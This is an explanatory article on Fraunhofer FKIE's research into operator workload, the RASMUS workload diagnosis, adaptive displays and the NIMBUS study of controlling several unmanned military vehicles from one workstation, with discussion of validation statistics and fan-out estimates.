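# Fraunhofer FKIE's research on operator workload and manned-unmanned teaming

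## What FKIE studies and the ideas it starts from

The Fraunhofer Institute for Communication, Information Processing and Ergonomics (FKIE) is based in Wachtberg, near Bonn. It belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large German applied research organisation, and works closely with the Bundeswehr (the German armed forces), civilian security agencies and industry. Its eleven departments cover how military information is gathered by sensors, transmitted, processed and presented to commanders for decisions. Its human factors researchers study operators, the people who supervise or control technical systems such as radar displays or drones. They want to know how much an operator can handle, how a machine could detect that an operator is near that limit, and how one workstation could serve several unmanned vehicles.

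The main client for this work is the Bundeswehr's procurement office, the Federal Office of Bundeswehr Equipment, Information Technology and In-Service Support (BAAINBw). It commissioned Fraunhofer FKIE's *NIMBUS*, a study from 2024 and 2025 of a common interface for the Bundeswehr's unmanned systems. In *Dynamische Adaptierung der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion auf der Basis mentaler Zustände*, a doctoral thesis written at FKIE, Fuchs (2023) thanks two people at BAAINBw who supported the underlying projects. A procurement office buys most of its equipment from industry, which helps to explain why FKIE mostly produces requirements, experiments and demonstrators rather than finished products.

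Human Systems Engineering, one of the two departments that share the work, focuses on what a person sees and decides at a console. It is abbreviated MMS, from the German for human-machine systems. Fraunhofer FKIE's *MMS* lists three research groups, one each for humans and automation, control centres and decision support, and information visualisation. The department also has a laboratory for adaptive interaction, in which the system changes its display or takes over tasks according to the operator's state. This line of research produced RASMUS, FKIE's tool for diagnosing critical mental states in real time, and dynamic adaptation management, the component that chooses what help to give.

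Human Systems Integration (SE) deals more with vehicles and the people who drive or direct them. Fraunhofer FKIE's *SE* lists crewed-uncrewed teaming, remote control, automated convoys and workstations inside armoured vehicles among its subjects. In Fraunhofer FKIE's *Blicksteuerung mit unbemannten Plattformen* (gaze control with unmanned platforms), an operator supervises a self-driving ground vehicle on a screen, using an eye tracker and a gamepad, and classifies objects that the software has already detected. The departments' subjects overlap, and NIMBUS, a study of unmanned vehicles, appears among the projects of Human Systems Engineering.

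### From Anthropotechnik to FKIE

The older German name for this field is *Anthropotechnik*. A German aviation physician proposed it in 1962 as the equivalent of "human factors engineering", the American researchers' name for the work they had begun in the 1940s to design better cockpits. Rainer Bernotat recalls in a 1987 essay, reprinted in *Ergonomie und Mensch-Maschine-Systeme* (Schmidt, Schlick and Grosche, 2008), that he and two colleagues then narrowed the term to mean fitting the technology to the human being. They used *Faktor Mensch* for the reverse task of fitting the human being to the technology.

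Fraunhofer FKIE's *60 years of military science research* traces military research in Wachtberg to the defence ministry's 1962 decision to set up an institute for electronics and computers in weapon systems. A research group from the Technical University of Berlin moved there in 1967 and grew into the Forschungsinstitut für Anthropotechnik (FAT), which Bernotat founded and led until the end of 1992. By 1999 the ergonomists formed a department of FKIE, then one of three institutes in the research establishment FGAN.

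FKIE joined Fraunhofer in 2009, two years after the German Science Council, which advises the federal and state governments, recommended the move. According to CORDIS's *German Science Council recommends integration of FGAN into the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft*, the council found that the FGAN institutes had too little contact with the wider scientific community and expected a civil research organisation to give them a better base. Schmidt and colleagues, who edited the ergonomics department's own book, report that the council's commission judged the department's research excellent.

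Some of FAT's methods matter for interpreting FKIE's later experiments. The institute mostly studied one person at one machine, in a simulator, with the surroundings held constant. Bernotat favoured simulators because they let researchers repeat and vary conditions, cost less than field trials and put nobody in danger. He also saw that the results could mislead. Engineers who know a system well make poor test subjects if its later users have no technical training, and fatigue and stress in service can push performance below anything recorded in the laboratory. He also distrusted averages, because a machine built for average performance is too demanding for half its users.

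FAT began by modelling people as controllers who steer or aim, and it ended that line of research in 1977. Computers were taking over such tasks, so the institute turned to the tasks that remained for people, which were monitoring, deciding, planning and finding faults.

### Load, strain and three ways to measure them

German ergonomics distinguishes two things that the English word "workload" tends to combine. *Belastung* is the load. Ulmer, in *Belastung und Beanspruchung*, defines it as a given demand or task that depends on outside conditions and not on the person. *Beanspruchung* is the strain that the load causes in a particular person, and it varies with that person's abilities. FKIE's researchers mean this strain when they set out to measure workload. Walter Rohmert, a Darmstadt professor closely associated with the distinction, chaired the institute's advisory board for many years.

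Suppose two operators have identical radar displays, each with eight unknown aircraft to identify and the same time limit for each aircraft. One has ten years' experience and slept well. The other finished training last month and is at the end of a night watch. Their *Belastung* is the same, but the beginner's *Beanspruchung* is probably much higher. A system that only counted the aircraft on the screen would help both operators or neither. In the FKIE paper *Adaptive Automation als sozialer Akteur*, Schwarz and Fuchs (2014) therefore ask designers to allow for lasting differences between people, such as ability and experience, and temporary ones, such as sleep. They recommend measuring each person's baseline on the day.

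The simplest way to measure strain is to ask the operator. A common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The ratings show how the task felt to the person who did it, which no sensor can do. But a questionnaire gives only occasional readings, and filling it in adds to the operator's workload, as Schwarz and Fuchs point out. An operator with eight aircraft on the screen has no time to fill it in, and answering afterwards means relying on memory.

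Physiological measures avoid the interruption because sensors can record heart activity, eye movements, pupil size or brain activity continuously while the operator works. But the same signal can have several causes. Pupils widen with mental effort but also when the room gets darker, and a faster heartbeat may come from concentration, alarm or climbing stairs. People also differ in which signals respond at all. Schwarz and Fuchs advise combining several measures and choosing for each person the ones that respond most clearly.

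Researchers can also measure performance. FKIE's experiments count a decrement when an operator does a task wrongly or does not finish it within its time limit. This is the outcome that matters to a commander, but it tends to come late because people compensate. Schwarz and Fuchs take their explanation from the researchers Veltman and Jansen, who propose that operators compare their performance with what the situation demands and try harder if they fall short. Performance can therefore stay level for a long time while strain rises, and by the time it drops, the operator may have no spare capacity left.

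Compensation also makes physiological data harder to interpret, because an operator who shows signs of high effort may be coping perfectly well. If the automation takes over tasks at that moment, performance may even get worse because the operator is less involved. Veltman and Jansen also found that people put more effort into flying a real aircraft than into training in a simulator. Thresholds set in a laboratory may therefore not carry over to service, which is awkward for FKIE because it does most of its research in simulators.

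FKIE's researchers concluded that measuring strain alone was too narrow. In *Towards a more holistic view on user state assessment*, Schwarz, Fuchs and Flemisch (2014) criticise many adaptive systems for treating the operator's state as workload alone, or for assessing fatigue or emotion separately and ignoring how such states affect one another. Schwarz and Fuchs list six dimensions: workload, fatigue, motivation, attention, situation awareness and emotional state. An operator who misses an aircraft may have too much to do, be tired, or be looking at the wrong part of the screen, and each of these problems calls for a different kind of help.

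### Situation awareness and the trouble with automation

The usual definition of situation awareness, from the American engineer Mica Endsley, is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A radar operator, for example, perceives a new contact on the display, understands that it has left the civil air route, and anticipates that it will reach the ship in four minutes. Any of these steps can fail. An operator may see every contact and still not grasp that one of them is a threat. Schwarz and Fuchs cite a figure from Endsley that 88 per cent of human errors in aircraft accidents were due to problems with situation awareness. Some caution is needed with this figure because it depends on how analysts classify errors after the event, when they already know what the crew should have noticed.

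Automation often fails to relieve the operator's workload. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", and FKIE's work on adaptive systems starts from her argument. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, but the operator remains responsible for watching the machine and doing whatever it cannot. Watching is tiring, and the other remaining tasks are harder than average because the easy ones have been automated.

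During a long quiet watch, the automation handles every routine contact and the operator has almost nothing to do, so attention drifts. Because the operator no longer works through the contacts one by one, their mental picture of the airspace gradually becomes incomplete and out of date, and over months their skill fades for lack of practice. When the automation fails, most likely in a situation its designers did not foresee, the operator has to notice the failure, work out what the machine was doing, rebuild the picture and act, all within a few minutes. Underload can therefore lead to overload. Fuchs adds that operators often could not follow what the automation was doing in the first place, and he finds the same difficulty recurring in automated cars and ships.

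Adaptive automation is one proposed answer. The system leaves tasks with the operator in quiet periods, so that the operator stays involved, and takes over some tasks in busy periods. Schwarz and Fuchs judged in 2014 that the idea was not yet established in practice, although laboratory results were often promising. Outside the laboratory, noise, heat, time of day and the changing task all affect the operator, and a system that reacts to a single symptom can easily get the cause wrong.

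### People in the loop and on the loop

The same difficulty appears in manned-unmanned teaming, where crewed and uncrewed vehicles work on one mission and people direct the uncrewed ones. For example, the crew of an armoured vehicle might send a drone ahead to look at a road before driving down it, which gives someone in the crew a second vehicle to look after.

How much work a drone causes its operator depends on what it may do without the operator's approval. Suppose its software detects a possible vehicle at the edge of a wood, away from the planned route. With a human *in* the loop, the software proposes a detour, and the drone keeps to its route until the operator approves. With a human *on* the loop, the drone turns towards the wood without waiting for approval, while the operator supervises and can call it back. If the operator is busy on the radio for a minute, the need for approval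 delays the detour by that minute, and the drone may lose the target. If no approval is needed, the drone makes the detour during that minute without a human having decided that it should.

An operator can be on the loop for some of an aircraft's tasks and in the loop for others, for example by supervising the flying but deciding personally whether an object is a tank or a tractor. Both arrangements can cause workload problems. Approvals take time and pile up as the number of drones grows. Supervision needs fewer actions, but it is a kind of monitoring that people do badly. The two terms also describe only who has to act. An operator who approves every detour without looking at the image is formally in the loop, even though this is clearly automation bias, the habit of following a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Meaningful human control also requires the person to have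 the understanding, time and power to be responsible for the result.

### The design cycle

To turn such problems into a usable display, FKIE follows ISO 9241-210, the international standard on human-centred design for interactive systems. The standard describes a cycle of four activities. Designers first study the context of use, which covers the users, their tasks, their equipment and their surroundings. For the reconnaissance drone, they might find that the operator sits in a moving vehicle, wears gloves and listens to two radio channels. From this they derive requirements, for instance that the operator must be able to cancel a detour with a single press of a large button. Then they design, usually moving from sketches to working prototypes. Finally, they evaluate the design with users. If the gloved operator keeps hitting the wrong button, the team goes back to whichever earlier step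 contained the mistake.

Evaluation is the step that can prove the designers wrong, but a project may end before reaching it. NIMBUS has so far produced a description of the context of use, a catalogue of requirements and a demonstrator. Fraunhofer FKIE lists systematic user studies with the demonstrator among possible next steps.

Fuchs, who is at FKIE, partly disagrees with the standard. He argues that the term "human-centred design" still implies that technology is a passive tool, which takes a person's command, processes it and returns a result. An adaptive system acts without a command, based on sensor data about the operator, who then reacts to the change. Fuchs would rather treat person and machine as one system whose parts influence each other. The four activities are still useful for such a system, but evaluation is harder. To find out whether a display helps an overloaded operator,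 researchers must first overload someone and have a reliable way to tell that they have done so.

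## Detecting an overloaded operator and adapting the display

FKIE's researchers overload people with a simulated naval air-surveillance task. The participant watches a map with their own ship at the centre. Aircraft appear as yellow symbols if unidentified, green if neutral, blue if friendly and red if hostile. An outer circle around the ship marks a safety zone, and an inner circle marks the range of the ship's weapons.

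Participants identify each new aircraft by its identification code and its route. One code means friendly. Any other aircraft is neutral if it follows an air route and hostile if it does not. Participants warn hostile aircraft that enter the safety zone and fire on those that continue into weapon range. They also occasionally receive a written message about a contact and have to enter it on the map by hand, which is slow and ties up their attention. Some neutral aircraft later leave the air route, which makes the task harder because participants have to notice the change and reclassify them.

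| Task | Priority | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on a hostile aircraft in weapon range | 500 | 10 seconds |
| Warn a hostile aircraft in the safety zone | 400 | 20 seconds |
| Identify an aircraft inside the safety zone | 300 | 30 seconds |
| Enter a contact by hand | 200 | 30 seconds |
| Identify an aircraft outside the safety zone | 100 | 30 seconds |

Naval officers advised on the choice and ranking of the tasks. FKIE then simplified the rules so that people without naval training could learn them quickly, but tried to keep the main mental demands of the real job. The time limits define what counts as a performance decrement. Fuchs cut the limits from 60 seconds to 30 for identification and from 90 to 30 for manual entries, because participants in preliminary tests had done too well for differences to show. The number of decrements therefore depends partly on how the researchers set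 the limits. It is useful for comparing conditions within an experiment, but cannot be used to predict how often a crew would fail at sea.

### How RASMUS recognises high workload

RASMUS checks five indicators every second. Two come from the task: the number of open tasks and the number of mouse clicks in the last 30 seconds. The other three are physiological. An eye tracker below the screen measures pupil diameter, and a chest strap measures respiration rate and heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats. Mental effort widens the pupils and tends to quicken breathing and lower heart rate variability.

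RASMUS evaluates the physiological indicators against a baseline for each person. After training, each participant works at a moderate pace for 120 seconds, and RASMUS calculates the mean and standard deviation of each indicator. From then on, it compares the average of the last 30 seconds with this baseline. An indicator counts as critical if this average differs from the baseline mean by more than one standard deviation in the direction that indicates effort. If at least three of the five indicators are critical, RASMUS reports high workload.

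The following readings are invented, but the thresholds follow FKIE's rule.

| Indicator | Baseline mean (standard deviation) | Current reading | Critical if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open tasks | none | 5 | above 2 | critical |
| Mouse clicks in 30 seconds | none | 14 | above 10 | critical |
| Pupil diameter | 3.4 mm (0.2) | 3.7 mm | above 3.6 mm | critical |
| Heart rate variability | 50 ms (10) | 44 ms | below 40 ms | normal |
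| Breaths per minute | 15 (2) | 16 | above 17 | normal |

Three indicators are critical, so RASMUS diagnoses high workload in this operator. If the pupils were slightly narrower, at 3.5 mm, it would not, although the operator would still have five open tasks. The diagnosis requires at least one critical physiological indicator, and the three physiological indicators can produce it by themselves, even if the operator has a single task and is merely alarmed. Two of these three depend on the same chest strap, so a badly fitted strap can spoil both. RASMUS does not use brain activity, although Fraunhofer FKIE lists papers from 2015 and 2017 on assessing an operator's state with EEG sensors.

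RASMUS can also diagnose passive fatigue and misdirected attention. For passive fatigue, which comes from monotony, it uses the same five indicators with the directions reversed. Diagnosing misdirected attention requires no physiological data. RASMUS reports it when the operator has selected an aircraft whose task has a lower priority than another open task, or when the only open task is not the one selected. It infers attention from the last mouse selection and not from gaze, so an operator who is studying the right aircraft but has not yet clicked on it counts as inattentive.

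### How often the diagnosis is right

FKIE first validated RASMUS in a study published in 2018 and later repeated the study with 15 new participants, who worked through a 45-minute scenario with quiet and busy phases. Whenever a decrement occurred, the simulation paused and the participant rated their mental effort on a scale from 1 to 15. The researchers counted any rating above 9 as high workload and compared it with RASMUS's diagnosis at that moment.

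There were 79 decrements. RASMUS recognised 64.3% of the high-workload cases (its sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 64.7% of the other cases (its specificity). The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which summarises both, was .645, where .5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect test.

For a yes-or-no test, the AUC is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. An ROC curve plots sensitivity, *s*, against the false-alarm rate, *f*, which is 1 minus specificity. A yes-or-no test yields one point on this plot, and straight lines connect it to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under the left-hand line is *sf*/2, and the area under the right-hand line is (1 − *f*)(1 + *s*)/2. Their sum is (1 + *s* − *f*)/2, which equals (sensitivity + specificity)/2. Here the AUC is (.643 + .647)/2 = .645.

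The rates fit 28 decrements with a high workload rating and 51 without. RASMUS diagnosed high workload in 18 of the 28 and in 18 of the 51. Participants therefore reported high workload in half of the cases where RASMUS diagnosed it and in 10 of the 43 (23 per cent) where it did not, compared with 35 per cent overall. Their ratings were also significantly higher when RASMUS diagnosed high workload. The diagnosis is informative, but a system that relies on it will often treat the wrong problem. The 79 decrements also came from only 15 people, so they are not all independent evidence.

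The researchers had tried to improve the thresholds by finding the values that best separated high from lower ratings in the data from the first validation. They lowered the threshold for pupil diameter to half a standard deviation and raised the one for heart rate variability to two. This increased the AUC on the old data from .730 to .780. On the new data, the tuned thresholds reached only .588, which was not significantly better than guessing, because the tuning had fitted peculiarities of the first group of participants. The original thresholds also performed worse on the new data than on the old, but they reached .645, and FKIE kept them.

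Nobody can observe workload directly, so the "true" state in these calculations was a self-rating, split in two at an arbitrary point. The split matters for heart rate variability, which did worse than guessing as a yes-or-no indicator on the new data but correlated weakly in the expected direction with the full 15-point ratings. In a later experiment, Fuchs increased the task rate considerably. The share of time with diagnosed high workload rose from 32 to 50 per cent, but participants' ratings of their effort hardly changed. The experimenters noticed that people who were visibly struggling still gave middling scores. If participants in the validation did the same, some of RASMUS's apparent false alarms may have been correct.

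### From diagnosis to help

Dynamic adaptation management helps operators only when high workload is accompanied by a performance decrement. Fuchs wants to give operators the chance to cope by themselves first, because help that comes too early could make them complacent and keep them from developing their own ways of coping. The decrement also shows which task has gone wrong, which helps the system choose a response.

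A drop in performance without a critical state also triggers nothing. Every form of help in the design is meant to relieve a mental state, so it would be pointless if, say, a software fault had caused the delay.

The disadvantage is that help always comes after a failure. If a hostile aircraft has been in weapon range for ten seconds and the operator has not fired, the system can react in the eleventh second at the earliest. Errors in the diagnosis also affect the adaptation. Fuchs disregards these errors in this version because FKIE had validated RASMUS. But FKIE collected the validation ratings at performance decrements, exactly when adaptation management uses the diagnosis, so the error rates apply here in full.

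Once both conditions hold, dynamic adaptation management sets a goal, selects a form of help, configures it, switches it on and checks the result.

The operator with the readings above has just selected a hostile aircraft that needs a warning, which is the most urgent task on the screen. Four unidentified aircraft are outside the safety zone, and one of them has been waiting for 31 seconds, which counts as a decrement. RASMUS also reports high workload. The operator is clicking fast and working on the right aircraft. Fuchs takes this pattern to mean that the operator knows what to do but cannot do it quickly enough. The goal is therefore to reduce the number of tasks through *automation*. The software identifies the aircraft outside the safety zone, and the operator deals with the warning.

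With slightly different readings, the same operator would get different help:

- Suppose the operator has clicked only twice in 30 seconds and is breathing 18 times a minute. Workload is still high, but work has stalled, perhaps because the operator cannot decide what to do. The system shows *help labels* that name the next step, such as "warn", beside the aircraft with the most urgent task.
- If the operator is clicking fast but has selected one of the distant aircraft while the hostile one waits, workload is high and attention is misdirected. *Scheduling* holds back new low-priority tasks until the urgent ones are done.
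- If workload is normal and the operator has overlooked the hostile aircraft, *visual cueing* adds a red arrow to the mouse pointer that points towards it.
- If workload is normal, nothing is urgent and the operator has selected an aircraft that needs no action, *decluttering* fades all such aircraft so that those with open tasks stand out.

Physiological sensors only help to decide whether workload is high. Fuchs argues that a wide pupil indicates a symptom but not its cause, so the choice between these forms of help depends on clicks, priorities and open tasks. Visual cueing and decluttering respond to misdirected attention and would work without any sensors.

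Each form of help has drawbacks. Holding back tasks or fading aircraft can hide something the operator needs for situation awareness, and an arrow can interrupt a train of thought. The system should therefore withdraw help as soon as the operator no longer needs it. In the full design, it does so when performance recovers, even if the critical state persists, because the operator is evidently coping. If the state improves but performance does not, the system tries another form of help for the same goal. If neither improves, it changes the goal. FKIE's simpler prototype has only one form of help for each goal, so the last step can only switch help off when its conditions no longer apply. Fuchs also built parts of the configuration step, which could, for example, make a cue more conspicuous for an urgent task, but did not test it in the experiments.

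To prevent complacency, the software marks every aircraft it has identified, and the operator is supposed to check these identifications by hand when things are quieter. When automation switches off, the identifications and marks stay on the screen, because removing them would suddenly return all the work to the operator.

The marks began as red badges, but some participants found them distracting and one described them as punishing, so Fuchs replaced them with a small question mark. A discreet mark disturbs the operator less but is easier to ignore. In the next experiment, participants tended to overrun the time limit for manual entries by more when automation was active. Fuchs suspects that they were checking identifications, which had no deadline, before making these entries. The experiment measured task performance and diagnosed states, but not how often participants caught a wrong identification,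 so it could not show whether the safeguard works.

### What the experiments found

Fuchs began with a preliminary study of FKIE employees, 30 of whom provided usable data. It tested the five forms of help above and an alarm sound for passive fatigue, each on its own. Among those who noticed the help, 78 per cent found the arrow useful, 73 per cent the automation and 67 per cent the decluttering. Yet none of the forms of help reduced the effort participants reported, and the help labels tended to increase it. Participants complained that the labels often appeared when they were already dealing with the aircraft. Scheduling held tasks back by only 6.4 seconds on average, which may have been too short to make a difference. The alarm sounded only 12 times in the study, and most of those who heard it found it annoying, so Fuchs dropped it.

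The tasks were too easy, which may explain why the adaptive display brought little benefit. High workload was diagnosed only 22 per cent of the time in the phase designed to produce it, so there was little to relieve. Participants may have liked the display anyway because they had read beforehand what help to expect and so believed it had an effect. An operator's approval is therefore poor evidence that an adaptive display works.

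Experiment 1 made the task harder and measured performance directly. Twenty-four FKIE employees, half of whom had taken part in the preliminary study, worked for eight minutes with each of the five remaining forms of help and eight minutes without any. They faced about six new tasks a minute. Fuchs expected the help to lead to fewer and shorter performance decrements and more completed tasks.

No form of help improved performance significantly. Decrements on warning tasks tended to be shorter with help labels, visual cueing and decluttering, all of which make the relevant aircraft stand out. But these differences did not reach the stricter threshold of *p* < .01 that Fuchs had set to guard against chance findings across five comparisons. With 24 participants, a moderate benefit can easily fall short of that threshold. There was also little room for improvement on the most important task,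 because in every condition most participants fired on hostile aircraft without any decrement. A logging error prevented a direct count of decrements, so Fuchs counted the tasks completed on time instead.

The help had more effect on the diagnosed states, and two of the five forms significantly shortened the average critical episode. But part of this effect could come from how RASMUS defines workload. Automation reduces the number of open tasks, which is one of the five indicators, so it can end a diagnosis of high workload even if the operator is just as strained.

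Experiment 2 tested the complete system, which could choose between the forms of help as the situation changed. With it, participants completed 17 per cent more tasks correctly and had 24 per cent fewer decrements on average, and episodes of high workload were significantly shorter. This is FKIE's best evidence for adaptive interaction. It fits the idea behind the design, that a system with several forms of help can respond to each problem that arises in eight minutes, while a single form can do little if it suits only some of them. But Fuchs had also refined the adaptation rules after Experiment 1, so comparing the two experiments does not show how much combining the forms of help contributed.

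The result also does not show that physiological sensing caused the gain. The experiment compared working with the adaptive system to working without its help. The system identified aircraft for participants and pointed out urgent tasks, which might have been just as useful if a missed deadline alone had triggered the help. To find out, FKIE would have to compare the full system with one that offers the same help but ignores the sensors. Another useful comparison would give participants the same amount of help at times unrelated to their state. If they did equally well, the eye tracker and chest strap would be an unnecessary burden on a warship.

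Naval crews might also benefit less, or differently. FKIE designed the simplified task for people who had learned it the same day, and the help labels in particular make up for inexperience. The three air-surveillance officers whom Fuchs interviewed beforehand confirmed that overload, fatigue and tunnel vision occur in their work. They said that experienced controllers notice their attention fading after an hour to an hour and a half, while beginners often notice it after 20 minutes. The interviews support the choice of problem but do not show that the system would solve it for a trained crew.

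Later work extends the diagnosis to emotions. The University of Stuttgart's *Diagnosis of emotional user states for affect-adaptive systems in safety-critical environments* describes a project that FKIE partly funds. The researchers use facial expressions to tell whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, and pupil diameter, heart rate, heart rate variability and respiration to tell how aroused the person is. RASMUS uses three of these signals to measure workload, so a system that measures both emotion and workload will have to distinguish fear from high workload.

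In an initial laboratory experiment, emotions affected performance differently from person to person. The researchers therefore sort people into "affective response categories" according to how their performance changes with their emotions, and they have validated these categories experimentally. The same anger could count as critical in one operator and harmless in another. According to the University of Stuttgart, the further steps are to develop an algorithm that assigns people to categories, classify their state continuously, and finally validate the whole diagnosis system experimentally.

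## Controlling several unmanned vehicles from one workstation

Fraunhofer FKIE found that the Bundeswehr mostly operates its drones, ground robots and naval vehicles separately, from control stations with very different interfaces. An operator who has learned one station may have to learn the next from scratch, and anyone who needs pictures from a drone and a boat at the same time has to watch two unrelated systems. FKIE began NIMBUS to find out what a common interface would need to let one operator or a small crew direct several unmanned vehicles of any kind (UxVs) without becoming overloaded.

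### How many vehicles one person can run

Even with a common interface, an operator can monitor only a limited number of vehicles at once. Human-robot interaction researchers outside FKIE estimate this limit with fan-out, the number of robots one person can run effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to that level.

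fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. It takes up 10 seconds in every 60, a sixth of the operator's time, so the fan-out is six. After dealing with one drone, the operator has 50 seconds to attend to the other five before the first needs help again.

With six drones, however, this operator is busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, four drones keep the operator busy 67 per cent of the time and five 83 per cent, so four would be a more sensible limit.

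Drones also do not need help in a convenient order. If two need it at once, one has to wait, and if the operator has not noticed a problem, the drone waits until they do. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 15 seconds before the operator attends to it, the estimate drops from six to three.

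To measure the waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences, with three people at each of four levels of automation. At the lowest level, operators had a table of times and targets. At the highest, the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. On average, queues caused 35 seconds of waiting and lost situation awareness caused 264 seconds. Including the measured waiting times in the formula reduced estimated capacity under high workload by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the level of automation. The smallest reduction was at the highest level, where the operator was on the loop and had the least to do.

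When the software highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule, participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Three participants per level are too few to rank the designs reliably. The researchers also measured situation awareness indirectly, counting it as lost whenever a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing.

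Switching between vehicles also takes time, because the operator has to work out where the next robot is, what it was doing and what has gone wrong. Olsen and Goodrich think this is probably the largest limit on fan-out. They expect it to be worse with different types of robot, because the operator must also remember what each type can do. Interaction time therefore grows with the number and variety of vehicles, whereas the simple formula treats it as fixed. This is a particular difficulty for NIMBUS, which is meant to combine aircraft, boats and ground robots.

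In Olsen and Wood's 2004 study *Fan-out*, the number of robots one person could keep active depended more on the robots' abilities than on the display. Eight people searched mazes with up to 18 simulated robots. They kept an average of 1.5 robots active if the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 if the robots could plan a way around. When a lower screen resolution forced participants to scroll, the averages fell to 1.1 and 4.0. The simulated robots never crashed, so the absolute numbers are probably too high for real vehicles.

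Operators also intervene earlier than necessary if they do not trust a robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the time a robot can manage alone from the time its operator thinks it can. In the study, a model based on this distinction predicted fan-out better than the two most common older models, both of which overestimated it. By the simple formula, an operator who checks a drone after 20 seconds, although it could have flown alone for 50, can run three such drones instead of six.

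### What the Bundeswehr has and what its operators want

FKIE started NIMBUS in 2024 with an inventory of the unmanned systems in use. In the air, they range from the Black Hornet, a hand-sized reconnaissance helicopter, to the Heron TP, a large long-endurance drone. On land, the Bundeswehr has bomb-disposal robots such as tEODor and PackBot. At sea, it has Seehund minesweeping boats and REMUS 100 underwater vehicles, among others. FKIE recorded each system's purpose, range, weight, armament, operating height or depth, and the branch that uses it. These differences affect how long an operator can leave a vehicle alone, because a ground robot can usually stop and wait, while a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying.

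FKIE then ran an online survey of 20 unmanned-vehicle operators from the Army and Air Force. They reported that land and air forces already work together in many types of mission, but much less often with the maritime, cyber and space domains. They gave their current control stations middling ratings. They wanted more automation, especially for navigation, provided they could see what it was doing.

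The survey's twenty participants are enough to reveal common complaints but too few to represent all the Bundeswehr's operators, and none came from the Navy. A naval operator might have reported more cooperation at sea, and would have known which functions a boat's control station lacks. A neutral average rating can also hide the difference between a good control station and a bad one.

From the inventory and the survey, FKIE drew up a list of requirements. The system should largely automate navigation, while a human keeps control of the payload, whether a camera or a weapon, and its effects. Operators should be able to adapt displays and controls to their needs, and critical conditions should trigger both a sound and a visual signal. FKIE also considered elements such as the map, the vehicle's position and route, the camera image, engine values and past messages, and specified which must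 always be visible and which should appear only when the situation calls for them.

Automated navigation lengthens neglect time, but the operator still spends interaction time controlling the payload. This time cannot shrink much if the operator is to look at the image properly. The number of vehicles one person can run, or fan-out, may therefore depend mainly on how often their payloads require a decision. Three drones that find nothing for an hour could be easier to supervise than one that detects a possible target every minute.

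FKIE also examined existing products, from commercial command software to the open-source drone program QGroundControl. It found capable tools for individual purposes, but hardly any could control several vehicles across domains through a standardised interface.

### The crew and the cable in the Baltic

Crews of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles divide their work differently and use different titles. In 2025 FKIE compared roles such as mission commander, vehicle operator, payload operator, intelligence analyst and safety director, and combined them into one model for all domains. Fan-out estimates assume that one person does everything for each vehicle. If a payload operator handles the cameras of four drones and a colleague supervises their flight, each has fewer kinds of task, but they need time to talk to each other. A shared set of roles at least makes clear who should respond to a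 warning. FKIE also developed TISA, a framework for assessing human control over the vehicles.

FKIE applied the design to a scenario about protecting C-Lion1, a communications cable between Finland and Germany. The Air Force sends a Heron drone with maritime sensors, and the Navy contributes several unmanned boats and a remotely operated underwater vehicle. Together, the vehicles have to identify suspicious ships above the cable, inspect the area and detect any tampering. FKIE took account of maritime law, the limits of Germany's exclusive economic zone and the location of Bundeswehr bases. Most of the vehicles belong to the Navy, which was missing from the survey.

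The demonstrator combines a 27-inch touchscreen with a Meta Quest 3, a commercial mixed-reality headset. The touchscreen shows a map of the whole situation, the mission's tasks and a list of the available vehicles sorted by type. The operator puts on the headset to steer the underwater vehicle. The map stays in view as a floating panel, either in a fully virtual scene or over the real room.

Suppose the Heron detects a ship that has slowed down above the cable. The operator selects the nearest boat on the touchscreen and sends it there, then puts on the headset to inspect the seabed with the underwater vehicle, which needs continuous steering. Its neglect time is close to zero, so the formula gives a fan-out of one, and it takes up all the operator's attention. The Heron and the boats must operate unsupervised or have another person supervise them. FKIE uses the floating map to keep the operator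 aware of them. But an operator who is guiding a vehicle along a cable in murky water may not look at the map, and in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment unnoticed problems caused far more waiting than queues did.

Only a study with operators can show whether the panel works. FKIE has suggested user studies with members of the Air Force, Navy and Army that would measure usability, workload, situation awareness and trust in the automation. It also suggests connecting the demonstrator to real vehicles and simulations. The project's publications include a March 2026 conference paper on putting meaningful human control into practice, but no user study of the demonstrator.

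### Steering by gaze and testing outdoors

In its gaze-control project, FKIE had real users try another way of directing a ground vehicle. The operator sits in front of three monitors, each with an eye tracker. A symbol marks each detected object, and a cursor shows where the operator is looking. If the cursor is slightly off, the operator corrects it with a gamepad before classifying the object. The gamepad matters because people constantly look at things they do not want to select. FKIE warns that designers must weigh the reliability of the input against the consequences of an error, particularly for firing a weapon.

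The same workstation can control a simulated vehicle or receive the camera image from a real one. During trials, researchers can change the size, shape and behaviour of the symbols from a tablet. In a first exploratory study, the accuracy of the eye tracking surprised all the participants, and FKIE concluded that the prototype could be highly usable. The participants' surprise is weak evidence that the prototype is better than a mouse or gamepad alone. FKIE reported no error rates or completion times, but planned to collect them in later experiments comparing specific designs.

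FKIE later added speech input because the gamepad offered only four classifications. An operator can now look at an object and say what it is. FKIE left the question of whether this makes the work easier or reduces errors to further studies. Even if it does, it may do little to increase the number of vehicles one operator can control. Olsen and Goodrich argue that physically entering a command is rarely the main part of an interaction. Understanding the situation and deciding what to do usually take longer, and pointing with the eyes does not speed up either step.

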